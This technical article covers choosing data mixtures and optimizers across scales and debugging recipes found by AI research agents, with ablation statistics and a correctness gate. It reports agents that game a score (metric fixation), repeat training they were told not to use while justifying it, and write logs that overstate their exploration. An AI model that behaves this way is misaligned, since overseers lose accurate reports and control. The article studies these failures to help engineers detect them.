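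They propose training proxies at a learning rate so small that only the first term matters. Across 23 data recipes, rankings from these proxies had a correlation above 0.95 with rankings from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each recipe. This is surprising because such proxies hardly learn anything. The proof covers only a simplified kind of network. In practice, a search record should include the proxies' learning rate along with their scores.

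### Data that runs out

Run length also matters when good data is scarce, because a longer run with the same mixture repeats that data more often. A run of $T$ tokens that draws a share $h$ of them from a dataset of $n$ tokens goes through that dataset $Th/n$ times.

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured how far short runs mislead a search when they repeat a small dataset less often than the full run does. They mixed WikiText, about 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia articles, with web text, and judged the models by their loss on held-out WikiText. For the target, a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, which makes about five passes through the articles. In runs one-sixteenth as long, the best mixture was WikiText alone, which makes about two passes in a short run but would make 32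 in the full one.

The remedy was to shrink the datasets along with the run. With one-sixteenth of the documents and one-sixteenth of the tokens, the factor cancels:

$$\frac{(T/16)\, h}{n/16} = \frac{Th}{n}$$

A search over these matched runs chose a mixture within 10 percentage points of the best, compared with 85 points away before. The short and long runs used the same model size, so model size can't explain the difference.

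The correction made predictions worse for a 30-million-parameter model, which did best with about 24 passes in the full run and had too little distinct text left after the cut. At 1.17 billion parameters, extrapolating from three or four run lengths without the correction eventually became more accurate, but by then the search had used 44% to 94% of the tokens in the target run. The team ran most configurations only once, but repeated five under each method with three seeds, and the loss shifted by at most 0.0085.

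Repeated data is an especially easy cause to miss when debugging a large run. A model that has seen the same articles 32 times keeps getting better at predicting them, so the training loss keeps falling even though the loss on new articles can rise.

### How K2-Horizon chose its mixture

*K2-Horizon* tried to predict how the rankings of data mixtures would change with scale. It compared three mixtures made from the same sources. The web-heavy mixture contained 36.8% web text and 4.1% instruction data (questions or tasks with answers). The SFT-heavy mixture contained 23.0% web text and 13.1% instruction data. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the stage that normally uses instruction data. The third mixture emphasized mathematics.

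For each mixture, the team trained 33 small models with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters on at most 59 billion tokens. For each mixture and validation set, it fitted a curve to show how loss falls as model size and the amount of data increase, then extended the curve to production models trained on 20 trillion tokens. It converted the predicted losses into scores on 13 benchmarks, using functions fitted to earlier experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

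| Mixture | Measured mean score, 1.5 billion parameters | Predicted mean score, 31.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| SFT-heavy | 40.5 | 55.1 |

In the small models, the SFT-heavy mixture led at every checkpoint. The predicted order at 31.2 billion parameters was the reverse, with the web-heavy mixture first on 11 of the 13 benchmarks and the math-heavy mixture second overall with 56.7. The team followed the prediction and derived its production mixtures from the web-heavy candidate.

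Nobody has trained the SFT-heavy mixture at full scale, so the reversal is still a forecast. The forecast extends the curves to models about 20 times larger than any in the fit and to about 340 times as many tokens, and a gap of 2.3 points is small for an extrapolation that large.

Repeated data, at least, probably doesn't undermine the choice of mixture. The instruction data that *K2-Horizon* lists totals roughly 0.75 trillion tokens. A 20-trillion-token run on the SFT-heavy mixture would go through it about three and a half times, while none of the small runs needed to repeat it. Curves fitted to the small runs would therefore tend to overestimate how well the SFT-heavy mixture performs at 20 trillion tokens, and it still came last. The overestimate may be slight, since earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new data.

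If the forecast is right, choosing by the measured scores would have lowered benchmark results by about two points without affecting the loss curve. The team would have had little reason to suspect the data, since that mixture had scored best throughout its experiments.

### Optimizers and schedules at larger scale

It is also uncertain whether optimizer comparisons hold at larger scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It defined speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needs. Many earlier papers had claimed a twofold speedup, but much of that came from weak baselines. In one widely copied recipe, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

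The best speedup over a well-tuned AdamW was 1.4 times on the smallest models and about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where the speedup no longer led to better benchmark scores. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Muon was best at up to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron, which also transform whole weight matrices, overtook it at eight times.

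Lion was the only optimizer in the comparison found by automated program search. It was at most about 5% slower than AdamW, but the gap widened as models grew. Its best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW, which is consistent with the larger value its update rule requires.

The learning-rate schedule can change how optimizers rank within a single run. Their loss curves crossed while the learning rate decayed, so the optimizer with the lowest loss partway through did not always have the lowest at the end. A search that stops weak candidates early to save compute therefore favours optimizers that reduce loss quickly at the start. Batch size can also change the ranking. Another 2025 benchmark placed Muon below two variants of Adam, and Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to that benchmark's smaller batches, where noisy gradients favour optimizers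 that average gradients more.

For schedules on their own, there is less evidence across scales. The K2-V2 team's experience with decaying the learning rate to zero, which helped a small model but seemed to stall the full run, is one example. Weight decay gives a clearer one, because its effect depends on the length of the run. *K2-Horizon* describes the dependence with a timescale,

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta \lambda T}$$

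where $\eta$ is the peak learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $T$ the number of steps. It is the fraction of the run over which weight decay lets old updates fade. Suppose a search settles on $\eta = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ in runs of 10,000 steps. Then $\tau = 1$, and early updates still count at the end. In a run of a million steps with the same settings, $\tau = 0.01$, and the weights mostly reflect the last hundredth of training. Neither number in the recipe has changed, but their effect has. The K2-Horizon team adjusted weight decay with this in mind, and $\tau$ comes to about 0.05 for its 7-billion-parameter model.

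### What transfer rules guarantee

Hyperparameter-transfer rules are used to adjust settings as a model grows. The best known, the maximal update parametrization (µP), sets each layer's learning rate so that one step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

The rule for scaling the learning rate $\eta$ with layer size can be derived from the optimizer's update formula alone. Adam moves each weight by about $\eta$ per step, and each output of a layer sums contributions from $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs. The changes in these contributions tend to have the same sign, so the output changes by about $\eta\, d_{\text{in}}$, and keeping this constant as $d_{\text{in}}$ grows requires $\eta \propto 1/d_{\text{in}}$. The same reasoning applies to Lion, which also moves each weight by $\eta$ per step. For Muon, the rule is $\eta \propto \sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$, where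 $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that the speedups had shrunk because the settings were poorly scaled. With µP and weight decay proportional to 1/width, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished without the correct scaling.

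This doesn't settle the dispute with Wen, Hall and colleagues, who tuned thoroughly on smaller models, extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion parameters, and checked those settings at that size only for AdamW. Small errors matter a great deal in such comparisons. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute. On that basis, speedups of 1.4x and 1.1x differ by only about 1% in loss, so an optimizer that seems to fail at scale may just have the wrong learning rate.

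µP has a narrow guarantee. It describes what happens as width approaches infinity, with the batch size and number of steps fixed. At realistic widths the best learning rate can still drift, and Qiu and colleagues found large drifts for some optimizers, which they reduced by processing weight matrices in blocks and controlling the size of each update directly. The weight-decay rule comes from experiments. None of this says whether a setting will survive a longer run or a new data mixture.

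### An invented example with three domains

In an invented example, a team searches for a mixture with small models trained on 2 billion tokens, then trains a larger model on 40 billion. The team's medical dataset has only 200 million tokens. The default mixture contains 78% web text, 20% code and 2% medical text, while the searched one contains 50%, 40% and 10%. The team judges both by an average of held-out losses, weighted 60% for web text, 35% for code and 5% for medical text.

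| Run | Web | Code | Medical | Weighted average | Passes through medical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, default | 3.40 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 2.920 | 0.2 |
| Small, searched | 3.42 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 2.832 | 1 |
| Large, default | 2.70 | 1.40 | 2.40 | 2.230 | 4 |
| Large, searched | 2.71 | 1.24 | 2.70 | 2.195 | 20 |

The searched mixture has the better average at both scales. But in the large run its medical loss is 0.30 higher than the default's, so the model assigns the correct next token in medical text about 26% less probability on average. This adds only 0.015 to the weighted average, and the gain in code outweighs it. The training loss would probably look even better, because the model has seen every medical document 20 times.

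The problem would show up in the held-out loss for each domain, compared with a default run at the same step, and in the gap between training and held-out loss on medical text, which widens if the model is memorizing.

To find the cause, the team could redo the two small runs with only 10 million tokens of medical text, which gives the same 4 and 20 passes as in the large runs. If the searched mixture now does worse on medical text, repetition is enough to explain the fault. If it doesn't, the small model may tolerate more repetition, as the 30-million-parameter model of Zhou and colleagues did. The team could then train the large model for 2 billion tokens on the reduced dataset, using a twentieth of the compute of a full run. Reruns at other learning rates would test Wang and colleagues' explanation. Running a few seeds per setting would show whether the differences exceed the noise band.

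### Finding the condition that changed

In the example, the search record might include only the reason 10% medical text was chosen, which is that it scored best. It would then leave out the condition that made 10% a good choice, which is that the small run went through the medical data only once. The large run changed the number of passes, the model size, the run length and possibly the learning rate and batch size, all at the same time. Any of these changes could have made 10% a bad choice, so the engineer has to test them one at a time. If someone had recorded that 10% was safe only up to about four passes, the engineer could have identified the likely cause from the table's last column.

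The compute needed for diagnosis depends on which condition is responsible. An engineer can test repetition and learning rate with small or short runs. If the best mixture changes because larger models learn differently, as the K2-Horizon team expects for web text, a small run can't reproduce the fault. The engineer has to train models of several sizes on both mixtures and check whether the better mixture changes with size.

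Hand-picked mixtures can leave the same gap, but the K2-Horizon team recorded that it expected instruction data to help early and then saturate, and web text to keep helping as models grow. This expectation may be wrong, but it gives an engineer a reason to vary model size first. People running a search could record similar information by repeating its best few mixtures at a second model size, a second learning rate and the full run's number of passes over the data, and logging which of these changes altered the ranking.

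## What the records of AI-run searches explain

AI agents that search for training recipes often write down a reason for every change, so someone debugging a failed run may be able to look up why a search-found component is there. The reason helps only if it is correct and still applies under that run's conditions. Several studies from 2026 published or analyzed enough of their agents' logs to check both.

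### What the agent writes down

Much of this work builds on autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. It gives a language-model agent a script that trains a small language model. The agent edits the script, trains for exactly five minutes and measures the loss on held-out text with code that it can't change. It keeps the edit if the loss falls and reverts it otherwise. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight, according to the guide *karpathy/autoresearch*. In the announcement quoted in *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, Karpathy explains that the improvements accumulate as commits in Git, which stores every version of the code. An engineer therefore gets an ordered list of all the changes in the final recipe.

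How much this list explains depends on the size of each change. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a search at University College Dublin in which one agent designed an image classifier over about ten weeks. The agent tested about 100 hypotheses, changing one thing for each. Before each run, it logged its motivation, the relevant literature, the exact change and the compute budget. Afterwards, it added the result and a short interpretation. Since the agent logged its motivation first, it couldn't adapt it to fit the result.

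*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes a much coarser record from Amazon. In one of its two systems, an agent rewrites the entire training script for every experiment. Before the script runs, a second agent rewrites it to remove bugs, without first describing them in words. On its first use, this second agent fixed 14 bugs, including one that would have left seven of eight GPUs idle for more than ten hours. The step clearly saves compute, but the script that runs contains edits that the original hypothesis doesn't cover, so an engineer would need both versions to trace a fault.

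### Tracing a setting to its origin

A good log can explain a setting that looks arbitrary in the final recipe. In the language-model task of Ning and colleagues, the agents raised the target ratio of training data to model size from 12 to 130. According to the log, an agent found in trial 7 that some attention layers were running on slow code, and it simplified the attention pattern so that all 12 layers could use faster code. In trial 20, the agents used the time saved to train on more data, which produced the largest single gain of the search, and they raised the ratio further in later trials. The high ratio therefore depends on the fast attention code. If the recipe ran out of time on different hardware, an engineer who had read the log would check that code first.

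Another of their recipes, for an image classifier, skips most of the validation checks during training because the search scored recipes by training time and those checks only produced logs. The reason is clear and correct, but an engineer with a failing run would want the checks back.

The agents in these logs also mostly reuse known techniques. Ning and colleagues report that their agents combined and transferred existing methods, and never proposed anything as new as the Transformer once was. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, searched for optimizer settings that would train a 124-million-parameter model to a target loss in as few steps as possible. In one round, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline.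 Their successful recipes drew heavily on publicly posted variants of Muon.

An engineer can therefore often look up how a component works, even if the search kept it only for its score, but the published explanation may not fit the new setting. Vision transformers normally use several attention heads in parallel, which lets them compare image regions in different ways. The Dublin agent was working on an unusual design that compares channels (the features computed from the image) instead of regions. Accuracy fell by 1.13 and 0.36 percentage points in its two tests of multiple heads, where an engineer relying on the usual explanation would have expected a gain.

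Sometimes the log records only an accidental reason for a choice. In the Prime Intellect search, Claude tested an optimizer variant called NorMuon because it was next on a list of untried tricks. Claude found another, Contra-Muon, only when it downloaded the latest public proposals after the team restarted it. An engineer can use these records to work out whose explanation to look for, but not to learn how either component works.

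### How often the reasons are right

The clearest audit of agents' explanations comes from *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Amazon system that speeds up the training of large language models, for example by changing how a model is divided among GPUs. Before each run, the agent states which bottleneck a change should reduce, how, and how large the gain should be. A shared catalog held lessons from past searches, written as general rules. The team checked these lessons against the measurements and found that about a fifth were wrong and several others held only for the workload on which the agent had learned them.

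Wrong lessons can also mislead later searches. One search on the GLM-4.5 model followed an incorrect entry about turning off tensor parallelism and never found the best configuration. Of the three searches evaluated on that model, the one that turned off tensor parallelism made training 55% faster, compared with 22% and 25% for the others.

The underlying language model's general knowledge could not replace the measurements. Fan and colleagues tested the model on the 106 entries that remained after the audit, without giving it the catalog. Its answers fully matched 19 entries and partly matched 59, but contradicted the team's measurements on about a quarter. For instance, it predicted that settings which merge or overlap operations would add up to a large gain, but they made no difference or slowed training down.

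These errors are about speed, which an engineer can measure within a few steps and which varied by only about 1% between runs of the same recipe. Explanations of why a change lowers the loss are harder to check, so they could well be wrong more often.

Another way to test a reason is to check whether it helps predict a result. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) collected pairs of code changes from public logs of 39 machine-learning tasks. In 296 pairs, both changes started from the same version of the code, but only one improved the result. A language model read a description of each change, a hypothesis about why it should help and a plan for implementing it, then chose the change more likely to work. It judged each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if the two answers agreed. It was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

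The predictions were much less accurate late in a search. On a larger set of 366 pairs, which included some where both changes had worked, accuracy was 82.8% early on and 56.9% once the recipe contained three or more successful changes. The model gave a consistent answer on 76% of the early pairs and 85% of the late ones, so it hadn't become more cautious. The share of changes that helped also fell, from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, and the average gain shrank from 3.6% to 0.3%. The last components added to a recipe are therefore likely to have the smallest effects and the least reliable explanations. Ji and Ding caution that later changes may simply have been harder to judge.

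Showing the model a few similar past attempts and whether each had worked raised its late accuracy to 83.5%. When Ji and Ding removed the hypotheses and implementation plans, accuracy fell to 70.2%, so these texts contain useful information. The test can't show how much the reasons helped and how much the technical details did, because both were removed together. It also doesn't measure the agents' own reasons, since a separate model wrote the hypotheses afterwards without seeing the results.

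Predictions were more accurate overall without explanations of past failures. Adding the recorded reasons for failure lowered late accuracy from 83.5% to 80.6%, and it was only 54.8% on the decisions where such a reason appeared, though those decisions may have been harder anyway. An engineer reading a search log should probably trust the record of what changed and whether it worked more than the agent's account of why something failed.

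### Errors in the log

A log may also mislead readers about what the agent was doing. Late in the Dublin search, the agent repeatedly noted that it should try a fundamentally different kind of operation, then proposed another small variation on the current one. Someone who read only the notes would think it had explored much more widely than it had.

In the Prime Intellect search, Claude said that Codex had not repeated any experiments with different random seeds during the novelty round. Codex had done so, but used file names that Claude didn't recognize. An agent that monitored the search reported 3,027 steps as Codex's best result when a run had already reached 2,949. Both errors were in summaries, and the run logs were correct.

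A failed trial in the log may only show that the agent didn't give the idea a fair test. Prime Intellect's agents often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting its learning rate, and Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished decaying. The team thinks this led the agents to drop good ideas too early, and gives the optimizer SOAP as an example from the first round. Both agents' final recipes use SOAP for some layers.

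Chandran and colleagues sorted such problems into five failure modes. Over twelve weeks, they ran more than 220 experiments on two systems for recommending books. The retrieval system finds books a customer might buy next, and each of its 60 or so experiments took 9 to 19 hours. The clustering system sorts books into a hierarchy of similar titles, and each of its 150 or so experiments took less than an hour.

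| Failure mode | What happens | Retrieval system | Clustering system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fragility | Crashes, timeouts and memory errors waste experiments | 18% of experiments | 37% of experiments in the worst run |
| Memory decay | The agent repeats something that has already failed | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Stagnation | The agent keeps making tiny changes to an exhausted idea | 5 or more experiments | 5 or more experiments |
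| Cost asymmetry | The agent ignores how much an experiment costs | Compute lost with each crash | 10 experiments wasted |
| Metric fixation | The agent raises the score without making the result useful | Not applicable | None of 15 runs met all three criteria |

These problems are reported in units too different to rank them by frequency, but each can leave misleading entries in the log. In one run of the clustering system, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the evaluation code couldn't process the larger output within its time limit. These experiments are logged as failures, even though they didn't show whether the ideas worked.

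Memory decay also shows how easily an agent can produce a reason. The agent in the clustering system was instructed not to train for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again because doing so caused overfitting. It tried this at least six times and, according to the team, justified such repeats by arguing that the context had changed. That argument is sometimes right. In one of Ji and Ding's own searches, lowering the weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 failed, while raising it in three steps to 0.35 helped each time. An engineer reading the log can't tell from the argument alone whether it is right.

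With metric fixation, a component can cause the failure even when the stated reason for it is correct. The clustering agent found that allowing more cluster codes raised its main score, which measures how similar the books within a cluster are. But many of the deeper clusters then contained only one book, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing. Engineers investigating the poor results would find a clear reason for the change and a real improvement in the score, so they would have to question the score itself.

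### Reasons that stop applying

Even a correct reason can stop applying when the conditions change. The Dublin agent first designed a model with 5.8 million parameters for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, then moved to a model with 22 million parameters and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three earlier decisions proved wrong in the new setting. They concerned mixup (training on blends of two images and their labels), label smoothing (making the target labels less certain) and drop-path (randomly skipping parts of the network during training).

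| Decision | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy | Effect on CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Use mixup | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Use label smoothing | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Stop using drop-path | +0.46 points | −0.60 points |

The agent had carried the old settings over without comment, and retested them only after the researchers told it to retune the training recipe. The log made the reversals easy to find because it contained a separate test of each setting. But it can't show what caused them, because model size, the number of classes and parts of the training procedure all changed at once, and most results come from a single run. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change. The shifts in the best data mixture and optimizer at larger scale are another reason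 to do this.

The scoring rule is another of these conditions. Claude's best recipe in the Prime Intellect search has a learning-rate schedule that ends at step 3,050, but the model reaches the target loss at about step 2,920. The search counted only the steps needed to reach the target, so someone who used the recipe for a complete run would enter a part of the schedule that never affected its score.

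### Components that don't help

Some components have no real effect, and the agent kept them because of a lucky result. Suppose an agent tries 100 edits overnight, none of which does anything, so the loss varies only by chance. It keeps an edit whenever the loss is the lowest so far. If every run is equally likely to be the best, the $k$-th run sets a new record with probability $1/k$. Counting the baseline as the first run, the expected number of edits kept is

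$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{101} \approx 4.2$$

If the standard deviation between runs is 0.002, the best recorded loss would be about 0.005 below the true average. The engineer would find four improvements in the log, each with a hypothesis that the result seems to confirm. Real searches also find changes that work, so the share of recorded improvements due to chance is unknown, but it probably grows as real improvements become rarer.

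Some searches guard against mistaking noise for improvement. ATTUNE counts a speedup only if it exceeds a noise band of at least 3%, and the benchmark that Prime Intellect used requires results to pass a statistical test. The Dublin search had no such protection. Its instructions suggested repeating experiments with different seeds, but the agent never proposed doing so. Several accepted changes raised accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points, which is 12 images in a test set of 10,000.

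Other components make the recipe worse. Prime Intellect's agents did about 10,000 runs using roughly 14,000 GPU hours, and the best recipe reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents were much better at adding components than at removing them. Only about 5% of the runs were in pruning rounds, where the agents tested removing components. In the most thorough round, removing harmful components improved Claude's result by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record. The agent also retuned some settings in that round, which may account for part of the gain.

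Before that pruning, the best recipe in a search of thousands of runs contained parts that slowed training. Some may have entered by luck, and others may have helped at first but become harmful after later additions. These parts had descriptions and good scores, so reading the log would not have been enough to find them.

### What removal experiments cost

The number of removal experiments grows quickly if changes can affect one another. For a recipe with 12 changes, removing each one separately takes 12 experiments. Removing every pair takes another 66, and testing every combination takes $2^{12} = 4{,}096$.

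One run per experiment may not be enough if the effect is smaller than the noise band. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the difference that the engineer wants to detect. With a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each version of the recipe needs about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. To detect a difference of 0.001 when $\sigma$ is 0.002, $n$ is about 63. All 12 removals can share one set of runs of the full recipe, which gives a total of $13 \times 63 = 819$ runs. Five-minute runs like those in autoresearch would take less than three days on one GPU. With runs of nine hours, the shortest in Amazon's retrieval system, the same test would take 307 days if the runs followed one another.

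Twelve tests also produce more false alarms than one. If the tests were independent and none of the components mattered, there would be a 46% chance that at least one component appeared to matter. Correcting for this raises the number of runs needed to about 110 per version.

A balanced design can reduce the number of runs. Each run includes about half of the 12 changes, and each change appears in exactly half of the runs. With 128 runs, 64 include a given change and 64 don't, so the engineer can estimate all 12 average effects about as precisely as with the 819-run test. But these effects are averaged over many partial recipes, so a change may have a different effect in the complete recipe. Some of the partial recipes may also not train at all.

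Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect, because the number of runs needed falls with the square of the difference. At the same noise level, a difference of 0.01 should be visible in a single pair of runs. The Dublin agent's first accepted change, adding a small feedforward network to each attention block, raised accuracy by 21.4 points and accounted for about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. An effect that large can be confirmed without 63 runs, so the statistics matter most for small, silent regressions.

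A divergence is easier to see but can also happen by chance. If a recipe fails every time and a run with one component removed trains normally, that component is very likely involved. If the recipe fails in only 30% of runs, one successful run without the component proves little. Even if the removal had no effect, three successful runs in a row would happen about a third of the time. It takes nine to bring that probability below 5%.

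### When components interact

Removing one component at a time can give the wrong answer even when each effect is measured perfectly. The invented losses below show three ways this can happen with two components, A and B.

| Relationship | Both | Without A | Without B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 2.900 | 2.900 | 2.900 | 2.950 |
| B repairs damage done by A | 2.900 | 2.900 | 2.920 | 2.900 |
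| One helps, but both are too much | 2.920 | 2.900 | 2.900 | 2.940 |

When either of two components is enough, each looks useless if only that one is removed, but removing both would raise the loss by 0.050. This could happen if both components prevent the same instability.

If one part of a recipe, B, only repairs damage done by another part, A, the recipe would do just as well without either. Removing one part at a time doesn't reveal this, because the loss rises without B and doesn't change without A, so B looks valuable and A looks harmless. For example, a tight limit on gradients might only be compensating for a learning rate that is too high.

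When two components are too strong together, as two methods of preventing overfitting could be, removing either one improves the result, so each looks harmful. An engineer who trusted these two separate tests would remove both and get the worst result of all.

To measure the interaction, the engineer needs all four versions:

$$I = L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{without A}} - L_{\text{without B}} + L_{\text{neither}}$$

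If the effects add up, $I$ is zero. Estimating $I$ takes four noisy averages, compared with two for a single removal. Detecting an interaction of 0.001 at the same noise level as before therefore takes about 126 runs of each of the four versions, or 504 for one pair. Testing all 66 pairs this way is rarely practical.

Real searches contain interactions of this kind. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that after Karpathy had spent months tuning a training setup by hand, an agent working on it for one night found improvements he had missed. Some of these improvements affected one another.

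A clearer example comes from one of ATTUNE's searches on GLM-4.5, a mixture-of-experts model. The agent first arranged the experts so that tokens no longer had to travel between machines to reach them. Training speed didn't change, so the agent concluded that the experts' location didn't matter. It then removed other bottlenecks. When a later trial restored both the old arrangement and the old pipeline depth, training was about 38% slower. The agent then concluded that the original setup had been so slow in other ways that it hid the communication time. Both conclusions are in the log, and an engineer who found only the earlier one would rule out the right cause. ATTUNE does instruct the agent to retest useful settings once the overall layout has stopped changing.

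The discrepancy is even larger in the Dublin log, where adding the feedforward network raised accuracy by 21.4 points at the start of the search, but removing it about 40 hypotheses later lowered accuracy by only 1.07 points. Components added in between may have made it mostly redundant, or the later test may have undone only part of the original change. Either way, an engineer can't use the gain recorded when a component was added to judge how much the finished recipe depends on it.

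### Using the order of the changes

When changes are listed in order, an engineer can locate a clear fault with far fewer training runs. Suppose the original recipe trains well, the final one diverges, and 12 commits lie between them. The engineer tests the version after the sixth commit. If it fails, the fault entered in the first six commits, otherwise in the last six. Repeating this finds the commit where the failure first appears in at most four runs, compared with 12 runs to remove each change individually.

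This method, known as bisection, also works for some failures caused by interacting changes. If two changes cause a failure only in combination, bisection finds the later one, because the recipe starts to fail when that change is added. The engineer still has to identify the earlier one. Bisection is reliable only if the fault stays in the recipe once it has appeared. One run per step is enough only if the fault can be recognized from a single run. If the loss differs by only 0.001, every step needs dozens of runs.

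Small commits make bisection useful. With a log like the one from Dublin, bisection would lead to one change and the motivation behind it. In Amazon's retrieval system, it would lead to a new version of the whole training script, whose differences the engineer would have to work through. People can keep equally good records, as the SmolLM3 team did when it tested every change to its architecture and data, but an agent that commits each accepted edit does so automatically.

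The agents' written reasons are most useful for deciding what to test first. Ning and colleagues' agents relied heavily on the shared log. Without it, they found 3 improvements in 200 trials instead of 16, and 61.5% of their trials ran out of evaluation time, up from 19.0%. The researchers attribute the timeouts to the agents no longer being told how close the current recipe was to the time limit. An engineer can use measured facts like this to narrow the list of suspects, then use the agents' hypotheses to rank those that remain. A wrong hypothesis leads to an extra experiment, which matters little when a run takes five minutes. But when a fault appears only after a trillion tokens, even the four runs of a bisection can require more compute than is available.

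## Tests of automatic checks and AI debuggers on known faults

Automatic checks can avoid expensive reruns by catching a fault within the first few training steps. Researchers test a check by planting a fault in a healthy run, or reproducing a previously fixed bug, and seeing whether the check detects it. They must also count false alarms on healthy runs, because a check that flagged every run would catch every fault.

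### ATTUNE's correctness gate

Fan and colleagues built a check of this kind into ATTUNE because a faster recipe can silently train a different model. In a mixture of experts, for example, limiting how many tokens each expert accepts saves time but drops the tokens over the limit. Another option, which appears to change only how GPUs exchange gradients, also stops the code from summing them in 32-bit precision. The job runs normally with either option, so an agent that looks only at speed would keep both.

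A gate outside the agent's control therefore checks each candidate recipe twice. Before training, a configuration check compares the settings that the candidate would actually use with those of the starting recipe, because one option can silently override others. It then looks up every difference in a registry that the agent can't edit. The registry forbids changes to the data, batch, optimizer, schedule, loss, routing or number format, and changes that trigger known software bugs. It allows changes that affect only how the same calculation runs, such as which GPU holds which layer. If the registry doesn't list a change, the candidate goes on to the second check, and the gate reports the change for a person to review.

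The loss check compares the two recipes' losses at the first training step. Both recipes start from the same weights and use the same first batch, so these losses should differ only through rounding. The gate rejects the candidate if its first loss differs from the original's by more than 5%, or if any later loss is infinite or undefined.

Fan and colleagues tested the gate on 460 healthy runs and 43 faults. It passed all the healthy runs. The configuration check rejected all 29 faulty configurations, and the loss check rejected all five faults in the forward pass, the code that computes the model's predictions. Both checks missed all nine faults in the update path, the code that determines how the weights change. The table shows some of the faults.

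| Fault | Models tested | Change in first loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shifted by one token | 4 | +190% to +872% | Loss check rejects it |
| Part of the attention calculation ignored | 1 | +151% | Loss check rejects it |
| Limit on tokens per expert | 1 | +7.6% | Configuration check refuses it |
| Learning rate ten times too high | 1 | −0.02% | Configuration check refuses it |
| Some gradients not combined across GPUs | 5 | 0.00% | Missed |
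| Load-balancing term removed from the loss | 2 | 0.00% | Missed |
| Loss computed on the wrong tokens, off by one | 1 | +2.0% | Missed |
| Gradients summed across GPUs instead of averaged | 1 | 0.00% | Missed |

The perfect score on configuration faults is weak evidence of how the gate would handle a new fault. Nineteen of the 29 faults were recipes the agent had proposed that divided the model's layers unevenly among the GPUs, which loaded the wrong weights into some layers. One of these was the fastest recipe in its search. All 19 ran before the registry listed the problem, and the team applied the finished registry to them afterwards.

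The loss check would have stopped all 19 anyway, because their first loss was at least 215% too high. It would also have caught the limit on tokens per expert. The other nine configuration faults changed the first loss by 0.5% or less, and the gate caught them only because someone had already listed them.

The other samples are small. The five forward-pass faults come from two bugs, one of which the team tested on four models. Even if all five faults were independent, a check that catches only 55% of such faults would catch all five about one time in twenty.

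### Why the first loss can't reveal an update fault

The model computes its first loss before the optimizer has changed any weights. Write $B_0$ and $B_1$ for the first two batches, $u_0$ for the update that the optimizer computes and $\eta_0$ for the learning rate. Then

$$L_0 = L(\theta_0; B_0), \qquad \theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta_0\, u_0, \qquad L_1 = L(\theta_1; B_1)$$

The update doesn't appear in $L_0$ at all. If a fault replaces $u_0$ with a wrong update $\tilde u_0$, the second loss changes by approximately

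$$\tilde L_1 - L_1 \approx \eta_0\, \nabla L(\theta_0; B_1)^\top (u_0 - \tilde u_0)$$

During warmup the learning rate is close to zero, so this difference is tiny. In these tests the rate ranged from $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ over the first few steps. Eight of the nine missed faults moved the second loss by 0.05% or less.

The ninth fault, computing the loss on the wrong tokens, does change the first loss, by 2.0%. But one healthy change in the same tests moved it by 1.98%, so a tolerance tight enough to catch the fault would leave almost no margin for healthy recipes.

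Fan and colleagues looked for a better signal in the same short runs. Healthy changes moved the gradient norm at the first step by anywhere from −68% to +907%, so no threshold could separate them from faults. Later losses were also unreliable, because from the third step on they differed between runs of the same recipe, by up to 16.5% at the fourth step on the model GLM-4.7-Flash. By the time a wrong update visibly affects the loss, healthy runs may differ by just as much.

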